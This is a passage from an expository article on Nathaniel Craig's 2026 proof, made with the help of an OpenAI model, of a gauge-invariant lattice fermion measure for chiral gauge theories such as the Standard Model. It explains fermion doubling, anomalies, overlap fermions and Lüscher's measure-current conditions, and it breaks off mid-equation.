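# Nathaniel Craig's lattice definition of the Standard Model, made with GPT-6 Astra

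## What Craig posted, and the problem it addresses

On 6 October 2026 Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, posted *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*. The paper proves that a class of theories whose left- and right-handed particles carry different charges can be defined on a four-dimensional grid of points while fully preserving gauge invariance, the symmetry behind the forces in those theories. This class includes the Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles and every fundamental force except gravity. Craig devised the strategy, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took the lead in the detailed proof.

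Craig describes the result as a "candidate nonperturbative lattice definition of the Standard Model". The Standard Model's equations fit on a coffee cup and agree with experiments across eighteen orders of magnitude in energy, but the model lacked an exact definition. Physicists mostly calculate with approximations to it, and nobody had written down the exact theory behind them. Craig explained this to a wider audience on 15 November in *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the first guest post on OpenAI's science blog.

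### Fermions, handedness and charge

Matter in the Standard Model consists of fermions: electrons, muons, taus, neutrinos and quarks. A massless fermion is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if its spin points the opposite way. All observers agree on which it is, because none can overtake a massless particle. A fermion field with both kinds has four components at each point, and a matrix $\gamma_5$ with eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$ separates one handedness from the other. A mass term couples the two, so an electron, which has mass, is a mixture of both.

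The forces come from gauge fields. A quark, for example, carries color, the charge of the strong force. Its color at each point is a list of three complex numbers, written using axes that are a convention, like putting north at the top of a map. Gauge invariance means that one can change this convention independently at every point of spacetime without altering any prediction. Comparing quarks at neighboring points therefore requires a gauge field, which relates the axes at one point to the axes at the next. The quanta of this field are the gluons.

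The changes of axes for the strong force form the group SU(3), the unitary $3\times3$ matrices with determinant one. The weak force has SU(2), and a charge called hypercharge has U(1), which consists of phases. Electromagnetism is a combination of these last two. SU(2) and SU(3) are nonabelian, meaning that the order of two rotations matters, while U(1) is abelian. Gauge fields have more components than the physical forces do, and gauge invariance keeps the extra components from affecting the predictions. Without it, some outcomes would have negative probabilities.

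Gluons act on left- and right-handed quarks in the same way, but the weak force acts on them differently. A left-handed electron and a left-handed neutrino form a doublet, a pair that SU(2) rotates into one another, while a right-handed electron is unaffected by SU(2) and has a different hypercharge. Fermions are chiral if their left- and right-handed components "transform differently under some symmetry" (Tong, *How to Give Chiral Fermions a Mass*, 2021). A theory whose forces act differently on the two components is a chiral gauge theory.

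A bare mass term for the electron would join two fields with different charges, so it would violate gauge invariance. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field makes up the difference in charge.

### What perturbation theory leaves out

Most calculations in particle physics use perturbation theory, which starts from particles that do not interact, treats the interactions as small corrections, and expands every answer in powers of a coupling strength $g$. For electromagnetism, where the expansion parameter is about 1/137, the first few terms agree with experiment extremely well.

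The expansion still does not define the theory. In general the series diverges, and some effects never appear in it. For example, the function $e^{-1/g^2}$ is not zero, but all its derivatives vanish at $g=0$, so every term of its power series there is zero. In gauge theories, effects of this form come from instantons, which are twisted configurations of the gauge field that no sequence of small corrections to empty space can reach.

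Sometimes the coupling is also too large for perturbation theory to be useful. Craig's example, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), is the mass of the proton. The masses of the proton's two up quarks and one down quark add up to about one percent of the total. The rest comes from the motion and interactions of quarks and gluons, where perturbation theory does not give reliable guidance. Lattice calculations do give the proton's mass from first principles. The MIT Physics Annual (2021) describes lattice field theory as the only known approach to the strong force at low energies that can be improved systematically.

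The lattice both defines quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, and provides a method of calculating with it. The course notes *Lattice Gauge* call the lattice "the ultimate definition of QCD" but add that the electroweak theory, which covers the weak force and electromagnetism, has no satisfactory nonperturbative definition. Craig's paper is about this difference between the two theories.

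### Sites, links and plaquettes

A lattice replaces continuous spacetime by a grid of sites a distance $a$ apart. Fermion fields have values at the sites. On each edge between neighboring sites sits a link, a matrix $U(x,\mu)$ that carries a color vector from the site $x+\hat\mu$ back to $x$, where $\hat\mu$ is one step in direction $\mu$. The links are the lattice form of the gauge field. If one changes the color axes at every site by a matrix $g(x)$, the links change as

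$$U(x,\mu)\;\to\; g(x)\,U(x,\mu)\,g(x+\hat\mu)^{-1}.$$

A single link therefore has little meaning by itself, since a suitable choice of axes turns it into the identity matrix. Going around a small square is different. Number the corners of the square 1 to 4 in order, starting from $x$, and write $U_{ij}$ for the matrix that carries a color vector from corner $j$ to corner $i$; against the direction of a link, that matrix is the link's inverse. The plaquette is the product around the square,

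$$U(p)=U_{12}\,U_{23}\,U_{34}\,U_{41}.$$

When the axes change, the matrices at the intermediate corners cancel, and $U(p)$ becomes $g(x)\,U(p)\,g(x)^{-1}$. The trace of $U(p)$ and its distance from the identity therefore don't depend on the choice of axes. For small lattice spacing $a$, that distance is proportional to $a^2$ times the field strength, the nonabelian version of an electric or magnetic field, so a plaquette equal to the identity means there is no field there.

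Quantum theory then asks for a sum over all possible configurations of the fields, the path integral. In ordinary time each configuration contributes an oscillating weight $e^{iS}$, where the action $S$ is a number computed from the fields. Lattice theorists replace time by an imaginary time. This makes spacetime Euclidean, with four directions on an equal footing, and turns the weight into $e^{-S}$:

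$$Z=\int \prod dU\; d\psi\, d\bar\psi\; e^{-S[U,\psi,\bar\psi]}.$$

Here $\psi$ and $\bar\psi$ are the fermion and antifermion fields. On a finite lattice this is an ordinary but very large integral. A small lattice with eight sites in each direction has 4,096 sites and 16,384 links. Each link carries an SU(3) matrix with eight free parameters, so the integral over the gauge field has 131,072 dimensions. No wave on the lattice can be shorter than two spacings, so the infinities that appear at short distances in continuum calculations do not arise.

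To calculate the proton's mass, physicists average the product of two combinations of quark fields with the proton's quantum numbers, separated by an imaginary time $t$. For large $t$, the average falls off as $e^{-mt}$, where $m$ is the proton's mass. They repeat this at smaller and smaller lattice spacings $a$ and extrapolate to $a=0$. DeGrand (2019) calls this stage "getting rid of the lattice" in *Lattice methods for students at a formal TASI*. Craig's theorem concerns the theory before this stage, at nonzero spacing. It leaves the interacting theory in continuous spacetime an open question, as Newsroom America also notes.

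The "measure" in the paper's title is the $dU\,d\psi\,d\bar\psi$ in the integral. A measure is the rule for how much each configuration counts before weighting by $e^{-S}$. In a school integral $\int f(x)\,dx$, it is the $dx$. The standard measure for the links gives a region of the group the same volume wherever one rotates it, which makes the measure automatically gauge-invariant. The fermion variables are Grassmann numbers, whose product changes sign when two of them trade places ($\eta\theta=-\theta\eta$), in keeping with the rule that no two fermions occupy the same state. Integrating over them gives a determinant. In QCD one can fix the fermion measure once and use it for every gauge field, but in a chiral theory on a lattice one so far cannot even get the right fermions.

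### Why a lattice doubles fermions

The trouble already appears in one space dimension. A massless fermion that moves to the right has energy equal to its momentum, $E=p$, because its wave equation contains one derivative in space. On a lattice with spacing one, the natural substitute for the derivative is the difference between the two neighbors. Acting on a wave $e^{ipx}$ it gives

$$\frac{e^{ip(x+1)}-e^{ip(x-1)}}{2}= i\sin(p)\,e^{ipx},$$

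so the energy becomes $E=\sin p$. Near $p=0$ this is the particle one wanted. But $\sin p$ also vanishes at $p=\pi$, a wave that flips sign from each site to the next. Write $p=\pi+q$ with $q$ small, and $E\approx -q$. The slope has the opposite sign, so this second particle moves to the left. In one dimension right-moving and left-moving are the two kinds of handedness. The lattice equation for a single right-handed fermion describes a pair, one of each.

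A one-sided difference, $\psi(x+1)-\psi(x)$, removes the extra particle because it vanishes only at $p=0$. But it makes the energy complex, $\sin p+i(1-\cos p)$, so probability no longer stays constant in time. The extra particle would be harmless without interactions, but it cannot be ignored here because gauge fields create pairs of the unwanted fermions as readily as pairs of the wanted ones.

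In four Euclidean dimensions the operator is $i\sum_\mu\gamma_\mu\sin p_\mu$, which vanishes whenever each of the four momentum components is either 0 or $\pi$. The lattice theory therefore has $2^4=16$ fermions instead of one. Each component equal to $\pi$ reverses the handedness, so eight of the sixteen have the original handedness and eight have the opposite. The textbook chapter *Fermions on a lattice* credits Kenneth Wilson with noticing this first and adds that cleverer formulations reduce the number to four, two of each handedness. A lattice version of the Standard Model can't have any of these extra fermions, because they would give every left-handed doublet a right-handed partner with the same weak charge, and no such partners exist in nature.

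Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that the problem does not come from a clumsy choice of derivative. Consider a free fermion on a lattice that looks the same from every site, with a Dirac operator $D(p)$, the matrix that stands in for the derivative term at momentum $p$. One would like four things from it:

1. $D(p)$ is a smooth, periodic function of $p$. This expresses locality, meaning that the operator couples a site appreciably only to sites nearby.
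2. For small $p$ it approaches the continuum form $i\sum_\mu\gamma_\mu p_\mu$.
3. It is invertible everywhere except at $p=0$, so there are no extra massless species.
4. It satisfies $\gamma_5D+D\gamma_5=0$, the usual condition for left- and right-handed fermions to remain separate.

The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem states that no operator has all four properties. In one dimension, this is because a continuous periodic function that crosses zero going up must cross it again going down. In three space dimensions, the energy operator of a two-component fermion has the form $v(k)\cdot\sigma$, where the vector $v$ depends on the momentum $k$ and $\sigma$ stands for the three Pauli matrices. Massless particles occur where $v=0$. On a small sphere around such a point, the direction of $v$ wraps around once, positively or negatively, and the sign gives the particle's handedness. Lattice momenta are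 periodic and form a closed space with no boundary, so the signs must add up to zero, which means that left- and right-handed species come in equal numbers.

Wilson's remedy was to give up the fourth condition by adding a mass that depends on momentum, $\frac1a\sum_\mu(1-\cos p_\mu)$. This mass vanishes at $p=0$ and lies between $2/a$ and $8/a$ for the fifteen unwanted fermions, which become too heavy to matter as the spacing shrinks. This is acceptable for QCD. Left- and right-handed quarks have the same color, so a mass term that joins them respects gauge invariance and breaks only an approximate symmetry, which is recovered in the continuum limit. In the Standard Model, the same term joins fermions with different weak charges, so it breaks gauge invariance.

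### Gauge anomalies

Even in the continuum, a theory with chiral fermions can fail because of a gauge anomaly. Integrating over the fermions with the gauge field held fixed gives a complex number that depends on that field. In QCD, every left-handed quark has a right-handed partner with the same color, and their phases cancel. In a chiral theory, a phase survives, and a change of axes can shift it even if the classical equations are gauge-invariant. Two descriptions of the same physical field then enter the path integral with different weights, which makes the theory inconsistent.

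The anomaly of a single species is proportional to a product of three of its charges, so the anomalies of different species can cancel. For hypercharge, the cubes of the charges must sum to zero over all left-handed fermions, counting each right-handed particle as its left-handed antiparticle. One generation of the Standard Model has fifteen left-handed components when counted this way. With the hypercharges multiplied by six to make them whole numbers, the sum is as follows.

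| Left-handed field | Components | Hypercharge × 6 | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark doublet | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Up antiquark | 3 | −4 | −192 |
| Down antiquark | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Lepton doublet | 2 | −3 | −54 |
| Positron | 1 | 6 | 216 |
| Total | 15 | | 0 |

The similar sums involving SU(2) and SU(3) also vanish. A theory can also have a global anomaly, which small changes of axes do not reveal. Witten's *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) states that only one kind exists in four dimensions for simply connected groups. For SU(2), it rules out, for example, a theory with a single left-handed doublet. An even number of doublets is harmless, and a Standard Model generation has four: three of quarks (one for each color) and one of leptons.

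Anomalies help explain fermion doubling. A finite lattice has finitely many variables, so if the action and the measure are both gauge-invariant, the integral is too, and no anomaly can arise. But a single charged left-handed fermion has an anomaly, so a gauge-invariant lattice theory of one should not exist. In the naive version, the doublers cancel the anomaly exactly. Any correct lattice definition of a chiral theory must therefore use the cancellation of anomalies between species at some step, and a recipe that worked equally well for the positron alone and for all fifteen components would be wrong.

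### The gap that stood open

By the end of the 1990s theorists had a way around the doubling theorem. The overlap fermions of Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger satisfy a slightly altered version of the fourth condition, with no unwanted species and an exact chiral symmetry at nonzero spacing. But the altered condition depends on the gauge field, and it leaves the phase of the fermion measure undetermined for each gauge field. A careless choice of phase breaks gauge invariance.

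Martin Lüscher showed how to choose the phase for abelian groups without perturbation theory, but for nonabelian groups he could do it only order by order in perturbation theory. Craig also lists nonperturbative results for particular nonabelian cases, including fermions in real representations, which are not chiral, and the electroweak theory with the magnetic flux of hypercharge set to zero. None of these results covers the full Standard Model.

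At a conference in Cairns, Srimoyee Sen of Iowa State University, who works on a competing approach, called the problem one of the "nagging unsolved problems" of the last forty years, though Sen thought recent work had come very close to solving it. Sen (2026) gave the motivation in *Chiral gauge theory and the strong CP problem*: "It's a question of principle. Can it be done or not?"

For a nonabelian chiral theory like the Standard Model, nobody had constructed a fermion measure that is exactly gauge-invariant at nonzero lattice spacing, depends smoothly and locally on the links, and does not require the gauge field to be weak. Craig's paper constructs one on finite periodic lattices, for gauge fields whose plaquettes all lie within a fixed small distance of the identity.

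## Overlap fermions and the phase they leave undetermined

Wilson's mass term removes the fifteen extra fermions, but it also joins left- and right-handed components, and a chiral theory should contain only one of the two. One might hope to keep Wilson's operator and simply discard the right-handed half of the field. For a wave of momentum $p$ on a lattice of spacing $a$, the operator is

$$D_W(p)=\frac{i}{a}\sum_\mu\gamma_\mu\sin(ap_\mu)+\frac1a\sum_\mu\left[1-\cos(ap_\mu)\right].$$

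The projectors $P_\pm=(1\pm\gamma_5)/2$ keep the states of one handedness and set the others to zero. The left-handed part of Wilson's operator is $P_+D_WP_-$. The second sum in $D_W$ contains no gamma matrices, so it commutes with the projectors, and Wilson's mass drops out because $P_+P_-=0$. Lüscher points out in *Chiral gauge theories revisited* that this leaves only the naive operator, with all sixteen species.

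### Building the overlap operator

Narayanan and Neuberger used Wilson's operator as an ingredient instead. Subtract 1 from $aD_W$ and multiply by $\gamma_5$:

$$H=\gamma_5(aD_W-1).$$

Unlike $D_W$, this Hermitian Wilson operator has real eigenvalues, so each eigenvalue has a sign. The operator $\operatorname{sign}H$ has the same eigenvectors as $H$, with $+1$ in place of every positive eigenvalue and $-1$ in place of every negative one. The overlap operator is

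$$D=\frac1a\left(1+\gamma_5\operatorname{sign}H\right).$$

The effect on the sixteen species is easy to check without gauge fields. At a momentum with $k$ components equal to $\pi/a$ and the rest zero, the sines vanish and the cosine terms contribute 2 for each component equal to $\pi/a$, so $aD_W=2k$ and $H=(2k-1)\gamma_5$.

| $k$ | Species | $aD_W$ | $H$ | $\operatorname{sign}H$ | $aD$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
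| 0 | 1 | 0 | $-\gamma_5$ | $-\gamma_5$ | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $\gamma_5$ | $\gamma_5$ | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | $3\gamma_5$ | $\gamma_5$ | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | $5\gamma_5$ | $\gamma_5$ | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | $7\gamma_5$ | $\gamma_5$ | 2 |

The subtracted 1 lies between 0, the value of $aD_W$ for the wanted fermion, and 2, its value for the lightest unwanted ones, so $H$ has opposite signs for wanted and unwanted fermions. The wanted fermion therefore stays massless, while the other fifteen have $D=2/a$ and become infinitely heavy as the spacing shrinks to zero.

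For a momentum $p$ between these points along one axis, with $a=1$, $H^2=\sin^2p+\cos^2p=1$. Therefore $\operatorname{sign}H=H$, and the eigenvalues of $D$ are $1-\cos p\pm i\sin p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to $\pi$, they move from 0 to 2 along the circle of radius 1 centered at 1. The eigenvalues of $aD$ lie on this circle for any momentum and any gauge field because $\gamma_5\operatorname{sign}H$ is unitary.

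The formula came from work on fermions in five dimensions. In 1992 David Kaplan studied lattice fermions with a fifth coordinate and a mass that changes sign across a wall. As Lüscher explains, one massless mode of a single handedness is concentrated at the wall and falls off exponentially away from it, while all other modes have masses near $1/a$ or above. Narayanan and Neuberger described such fermions through the overlap of two quantum ground states, which gave overlap fermions their name. Neuberger later found the four-dimensional operator above.

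### The Ginsparg–Wilson relation

Since $(\operatorname{sign}H)^2=1$, the overlap operator satisfies

$$\gamma_5D+D\gamma_5=aD\gamma_5D.$$

To verify this, insert $aD=1+\gamma_5\operatorname{sign}H$. Both sides become $2\gamma_5+\operatorname{sign}H+\gamma_5(\operatorname{sign}H)\gamma_5$, divided by $a$.

Paul Ginsparg and Kenneth Wilson had published this relation in 1982. They were asking what happens to chiral symmetry when one obtains a lattice theory by averaging a continuum theory over small blocks (Singh 2024, *Fermionic anomalies on the lattice*). The relation was little used until 1997, when Peter Hasenfratz discovered that certain lattice actions obtained by this averaging satisfy it.

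It replaces the fourth condition of the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem, $\gamma_5D+D\gamma_5=0$. To see how little it gives up, multiply by $D^{-1}$ from the left and from the right:

$$D^{-1}\gamma_5+\gamma_5D^{-1}=a\gamma_5.$$

The inverse $D^{-1}$ is the propagator, the amplitude for a fermion to travel from one site to another. The right-hand side does not depend on momentum, so it contributes only when the two sites coincide, and the propagator satisfies the old chirality condition exactly at every nonzero distance.

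The theorem's other three conditions hold as they stand. Lüscher, in *Exact chiral symmetry on the lattice and the Ginsparg-Wilson relation*, checked them for the free operator. The only danger to smoothness is the square root in $\operatorname{sign}H=H/\sqrt{H^2}$, and for free fermions

$$H^2=1+\frac{a^4}{2}\sum_{\mu<\nu}\hat p_\mu^2\,\hat p_\nu^2,\qquad \hat p_\mu=\frac2a\sin\frac{ap_\mu}{2}.$$

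This is never less than one, so the operator is smooth and periodic in momentum, and its coupling between two sites falls off exponentially with the distance between them.

All this might still describe a chiral symmetry that the lattice slightly breaks. In the same letter, from 1998, Lüscher found that the symmetry is exact at nonzero spacing if one lets it take an unfamiliar form. Define a modified chirality operator $\hat\gamma_5=\gamma_5(1-aD)$ and rotate the two fields by a small angle $\alpha$:

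$$\delta\psi=i\alpha\,\hat\gamma_5\psi,\qquad \delta\bar\psi=i\alpha\,\bar\psi\gamma_5.$$

The action $\bar\psi D\psi$ then changes by $i\alpha\,\bar\psi(\gamma_5D+D\hat\gamma_5)\psi$. The bracket equals $\gamma_5D+D\gamma_5-aD\gamma_5D$, which is zero. (Lüscher's letter split the correction evenly between the two fields. The version here, which Craig uses, puts all of it on $\psi$.) Rotating $\psi$ and $\bar\psi$ with different matrices is allowed because they are independent integration variables in Euclidean spacetime. The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem assumes a rotation by $\gamma_5$ alone, so it does not apply.

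The classical action of massless QCD is symmetric under a chiral rotation common to all quark flavors, but an anomaly breaks this symmetry in the quantum theory. Lüscher showed that overlap fermions reproduce the anomaly correctly. The rotation leaves the lattice action unchanged but changes the fermion measure, by an amount proportional to the number of zero modes of $D$ with $\gamma_5=+1$ minus the number with $\gamma_5=-1$. This anomaly is harmless because no gauge field couples to the symmetry. In a chiral gauge theory, however, the measure may also fail to be gauge invariant, even though the action is.

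### Admissible gauge fields

To include a gauge field, replace each step to a neighboring site by one that also applies the link:

$$(T_\mu\psi)(x)=R(U(x,\mu))\,\psi(x+a\hat\mu).$$

Here $R(U)$ is the matrix by which a link acts on the charge components of the fermions, fifteen of them for one generation. Wilson's operator becomes

$$D_W[U]=\frac1{2a}\sum_\mu\left[\gamma_\mu(T_\mu-T_\mu^\dagger)+2-T_\mu-T_\mu^\dagger\right],$$

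and $H$, $D$ and $\hat\gamma_5$ now all depend on $U$. If one changes the axes at every site, $D[U]$ rotates along with the fields, so the action is still gauge-invariant.

Trouble arises when a change in the links moves an eigenvalue of $H$ through zero. Its sign jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ or back, and $D$ jumps with it. The remedy is to allow only admissible gauge fields, those with

$$\lVert 1-U(p)\rVert<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every plaquette }p.$$

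The norm is the greatest length that the matrix $1-U(p)$ gives to a vector of length one. Witten recalls that Lüscher originally introduced this restriction for another purpose, to make the number of instantons well defined, which it does when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Without the restriction, an instanton can shrink continuously until it disappears between the lattice sites.

Hernández, Jansen and Lüscher, in *Locality properties of Neuberger's lattice Dirac operator*, proved that a plaquette bound also controls $H$. If the plaquettes, as they act on the fermions, lie within $\varepsilon$ of the identity, then

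$$H^2\ge 1-30\,\varepsilon.$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below 1/30, $H$ has no zero eigenvalues. With $\varepsilon=1/60$, for example, every eigenvalue has absolute value at least 0.7. The free operator satisfies $H^2\ge1$ because steps in different directions commute. With a gauge field, a step in direction $\mu$ followed by one in direction $\nu$ differs from the same steps in reverse order by a plaquette. If all plaquettes are close to the identity, the steps nearly commute, and $H^2$ cannot fall far below one.

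The bound of 1/30 is tight. In electromagnetism, where a plaquette is a phase, it limits the angle to less than two degrees. But it does not constrain the links themselves, since changing the color axes alters them without changing any plaquette's distance from the identity. Craig also notes that some admissible fields have zero field strength but still rotate a color vector carried once around the periodic lattice. Lattice theorists expect the restriction to become irrelevant in the continuum limit.

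Because of the gap around zero, $D$ varies smoothly with the links. It is also local, even though it contains an inverse square root. Hernández and colleagues showed this by expanding $1/\sqrt{H^2}$ in polynomials in $H^2$. Since $H$ connects only neighboring sites, a polynomial of degree $k$ connects sites at most $2k$ steps apart, and the gap makes the terms shrink geometrically as $k$ grows. Two sites $r$ steps apart therefore couple only through terms with $k\ge r/2$, which are exponentially small. For $\varepsilon=1/60$, their formula guarantees that the coupling falls by a factor of $e$ about every eleven steps. They also tested SU(3) fields from simulations, which were too rough for the proof to apply, and found that at large distances the coupling fell by the same factor every two to four steps, so the proven bound seems quite pessimistic.

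### Allowed states that move with the gauge field

The modified chirality operator squares to one, so it can take over the job of $\gamma_5$ in defining handedness. For the overlap operator, $\hat\gamma_5=-\operatorname{sign}H$. The chiral projectors for fermions and antifermions are

$$\hat P_-=\frac{1-\hat\gamma_5}{2}=\frac{1+\operatorname{sign}H}{2},\qquad P_+=\frac{1+\gamma_5}{2},$$

and the left-handed theory keeps only fields with $\hat P_-\psi=\psi$ and $\bar\psi P_+=\bar\psi$. The Ginsparg–Wilson relation implies $D\hat P_-=P_+D$, so the two conditions fit together and the action splits into a left-handed and a right-handed part.

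The allowed fermion states are thus the eigenvectors of $H$ with positive eigenvalues. In the first row of the table, $H=-\gamma_5$, so the allowed states have $\gamma_5=-1$ and are left-handed in the usual sense. In all other rows $H$ is a positive multiple of $\gamma_5$, so the allowed states have $\gamma_5=+1$. The field is left-handed at long wavelengths and becomes right-handed at the shortest ones, where the fermions are heavy anyway. With the ordinary projectors, the handedness is the same at every momentum, and extra massless species are unavoidable.

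The subspace of allowed fermion states depends on the links. On a lattice with eight sites in each direction, a fermion field with four spin components and fifteen charge components has 245,760 components. If every link is the identity, the allowed states form a subspace with half that many dimensions. Changing one link slightly changes $H$ and tilts the subspace. Its dimension stays the same as long as the links vary continuously through admissible fields, because no eigenvalue of $H$ crosses zero. The antifermion subspace depends only on $\gamma_5$, so it stays fixed.

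### The phase of the measure

To integrate over the allowed fermion fields, choose an orthonormal basis $v_1(U),\dots,v_N(U)$ of the allowed subspace and write

$$\psi(x)=\sum_{k=1}^N v_k(x;U)\,c_k,$$

where the $c_k$ are Grassmann numbers. The natural measure is the product of all the $dc_k$. For the antifermions, one basis $\bar v_l$ with coefficients $\bar c_l$ serves for every gauge field.

But nothing singles out one basis $v_k(U)$ over another. In a second orthonormal basis the same field has coefficients $\tilde c_k=\sum_l Q_{kl}c_l$, where $Q$ is a unitary matrix, and the measure becomes

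$$\prod_k d\tilde c_k=(\det Q)^{-1}\prod_k dc_k.$$

The determinant appears inverted because Grassmann integration defines $\int dc\,c$ to be 1, so if $\tilde c=qc$, then $d\tilde c$ must be $dc/q$. The determinant of a unitary matrix is a phase, a complex number of absolute value one. Multiplying even a single basis vector by $e^{i\alpha}$ changes the phase of the entire measure.

Craig writes the missing choice into the measure explicitly:

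$$\mathcal D[\psi]\,\mathcal D[\bar\psi]=e^{i\varphi_v(U)}\prod_k dc_k\prod_l d\bar c_l.$$

If one changes the basis at a given gauge field, the angle $\varphi_v(U)$ changes too and absorbs the determinant, so the measure remains the same. That still leaves one angle to choose for every gauge field. When there are as many allowed fermion states as antifermion states, the fermion integral gives

$$Z_F(U)=e^{i\varphi_v(U)}\det M(U),\qquad M_{lk}=\sum_x\bar v_l(x)\,(Dv_k)(x).$$

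This determinant is the overlap that gives overlap fermions their name. On an allowed state $\operatorname{sign}H$ equals one, so $Dv_k=(1+\gamma_5)v_k/a$, and $M_{lk}$ is $2/a$ times the inner product of $\bar v_l$ and $v_k$. The determinant of such inner products is the overlap of two many-particle states, one with all the $v_k$ filled and the other with all the $\bar v_l$ filled. *Analytic progress on exact lattice chiral symmetry* gives this form and connects it with the original formula of Narayanan and Neuberger. This form makes the phase ambiguity less surprising, since the overall phase of a quantum state is always arbitrary.

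A phase common to all gauge fields cancels in every expectation value because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The antifermion basis leaves only a phase of this kind. The fermion phase can vary from one gauge field to the next, and Lüscher, in *Chiral gauge theories on the lattice with exact gauge invariance*, stresses that it then does not cancel. If two gauge fields make contributions of equal size to the path integral, the contributions add when their phases agree and sum to zero when their phases differ by 180 degrees. If the two gauge fields are the same field described with different color axes, different phases also break gauge invariance.

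The phase has to vary smoothly and locally with the links. Choosing $\varphi_v(U)$ so that $Z_F(U)$ is always positive is gauge-invariant, but it leaves the phase undefined where the determinant vanishes.

### A state that comes back changed

The moving subspace does supply a natural way to carry a phase from one gauge field to the next, but the result depends on the route. A system with only two states is enough to show this. Take

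$$H(\theta,\beta)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & e^{-i\beta}\sin\theta\\ e^{i\beta}\sin\theta & -\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $+1$ and $-1$ at all angles, so it never loses its gap. The positive eigenvector, which stands in for the allowed fermion subspace, is

$$v=\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\theta/2)\\ e^{i\beta}\sin(\theta/2)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now hold $\theta$ fixed and let $\beta$ run from 0 to $2\pi$, which brings $H$ back to where it started. At each small step, project the current state onto the new allowed direction and restore its length to one. This rule adds no phase beyond what the motion of the subspace requires. The state is then $e^{i\alpha}v$, where $\alpha$ changes at the rate $d\alpha/d\beta=-\sin^2(\theta/2)$. Over the full loop $v$ returns to itself, but the transported state returns with a factor

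$$e^{-2\pi i\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

For $\theta=60^\circ$ the factor is $-i$, and for $\theta=90^\circ$ it is $-1$. Physicists call this a Berry phase. Multiplying $v$ by some other phase at each point of the loop does not remove it, because the factor relates the final state to the initial one at the same $H$.

The second difficulty in the example is that no choice of phase for $v$ is smooth for all $H$ at once. The angles $\theta$ and $\beta$ cover a sphere. At its south pole, $\theta=180^\circ$, the matrix $H$ no longer depends on $\beta$, but $v$ becomes $(0,e^{i\beta})$, which is different for each direction of approach to the pole. A different choice of phase can move this discontinuity elsewhere on the sphere but cannot remove it.

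For lattice fermions, the link variables replace the two angles, and $N$ states move together. After a closed loop in the space of gauge fields, the transported basis can differ from the original by a unitary rotation. The determinant of that rotation is the phase for the whole measure.

### Why QCD escapes

QCD contains left- and right-handed quarks with the same color, so its path integral includes the eigenvectors of $H$ with negative eigenvalues as well as those with positive ones. Together they span the whole space of lattice fermion fields, and that space is the same for every $U$. One can therefore forget about eigenvectors and integrate over the values of the field at the sites. Lüscher writes the measure as

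$$\mathcal D[\psi]=\prod_{x,\alpha}d\psi_\alpha(x),$$

where $\alpha$ now runs over the spin, color and flavor components. No link appears in it. The two-state example works the same way. At $\theta=60^\circ$ the positive eigenvector returns with a factor $-i$ and the negative one with $+i$, and their product is 1.

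## The conditions on the phase, and Lüscher's solution for abelian theories

In a chiral theory the negative eigenvectors are missing, so nothing cancels the phase. Lüscher determined the angle $\varphi_v(U)$ indirectly. He worked out how the measure should respond to a small change of the links, then built up the phase at any field by adding these small responses along a path from a fixed starting field. He did this for U(1) in 1998, in *Abelian chiral gauge theories on the lattice with exact gauge invariance*. A year later, in *Weyl fermions on the lattice and the non-abelian gauge anomaly*, he stated the conditions for any gauge group but could not show that a solution exists. Craig's proof meets these conditions.

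### The measure term and the measure current

Set the lattice spacing to one and change every link slightly:

$$U(x,\mu)\;\to\;\Big[1+\sum_a\eta^a_\mu(x)\,T^a\Big]\,U(x,\mu).$$

The $T^a$ are fixed anti-Hermitian matrices that generate the group, eight of them for SU(3) and only the number $i$ for U(1), and the coefficients $\eta^a_\mu(x)$ are small real numbers. Write $\eta_\mu(x)$ for the sum over $a$, and $\delta_\eta$ for the change that any quantity undergoes as a result. The allowed subspace tilts with the links, so the basis vectors $v_k$ change too. The measure term is

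$$\mathfrak L_\eta=i\sum_k(v_k,\delta_\eta v_k)-\delta_\eta\varphi_v,$$

where $(v,w)$ is the inner product of two fermion fields. The sum records how the basis vectors turn within the allowed subspace, and $\delta_\eta\varphi_v$ is the change of the explicit phase. In a different basis both pieces change, by amounts that cancel. So $\mathfrak L_\eta$ belongs to the measure and not to the basis that one happens to use for it.

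Since $\mathfrak L_\eta$ is linear in $\eta$, it has a coefficient for each link and each generator:

$$\mathfrak L_\eta=\sum_{x,\mu,a}\eta^a_\mu(x)\,j^a_\mu(x).$$

These coefficients make up the measure current $j$. Each is a real number that depends on the gauge field. When $D$ has an inverse, the fermion integral changes by

$$\delta_\eta\log Z_F=\operatorname{Tr}\{(\delta_\eta D)\,\hat P_-D^{-1}P_+\}-i\,\mathfrak L_\eta.$$

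The trace is what the change in $D$ alone would give, and the measure term corrects it because the space of integration also changes.

### What the current has to satisfy

The current must be a smooth function of the links. Physicists derive a quantum theory's field equations by shifting the integration variables slightly and requiring that the integral stay the same. Lüscher notes that this derivation fails if the fermion integrals jump or have kinks.

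It must also be exponentially local. If one changes a link at distance $d$ from the link where one measures the current, the response has to obey

$$\left|\frac{\partial j^a_\mu(x)}{\partial(\text{distant link})}\right|\le C\,e^{-\lambda d},$$

with positive constants $C$ and $\lambda$ that do not depend on the size of the lattice. Craig requires similar bounds on the response to several link changes at once. The fermion measure is not a product of separate factors for each site, so locality is not automatic. The current enters the field equations of the gauge field, and a current with long-range dependence would make the force at one point depend directly on fields far away. As $\lambda$ is fixed in lattice units, the range $1/\lambda$ shrinks to zero in physical units as the spacing does.

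Gauge covariance requires the current to rotate with the color axes:

$$j_\mu(x;U^g)=g(x)\,j_\mu(x;U)\,g(x)^{-1},\qquad j_\mu=\sum_a j^a_\mu T^a,$$

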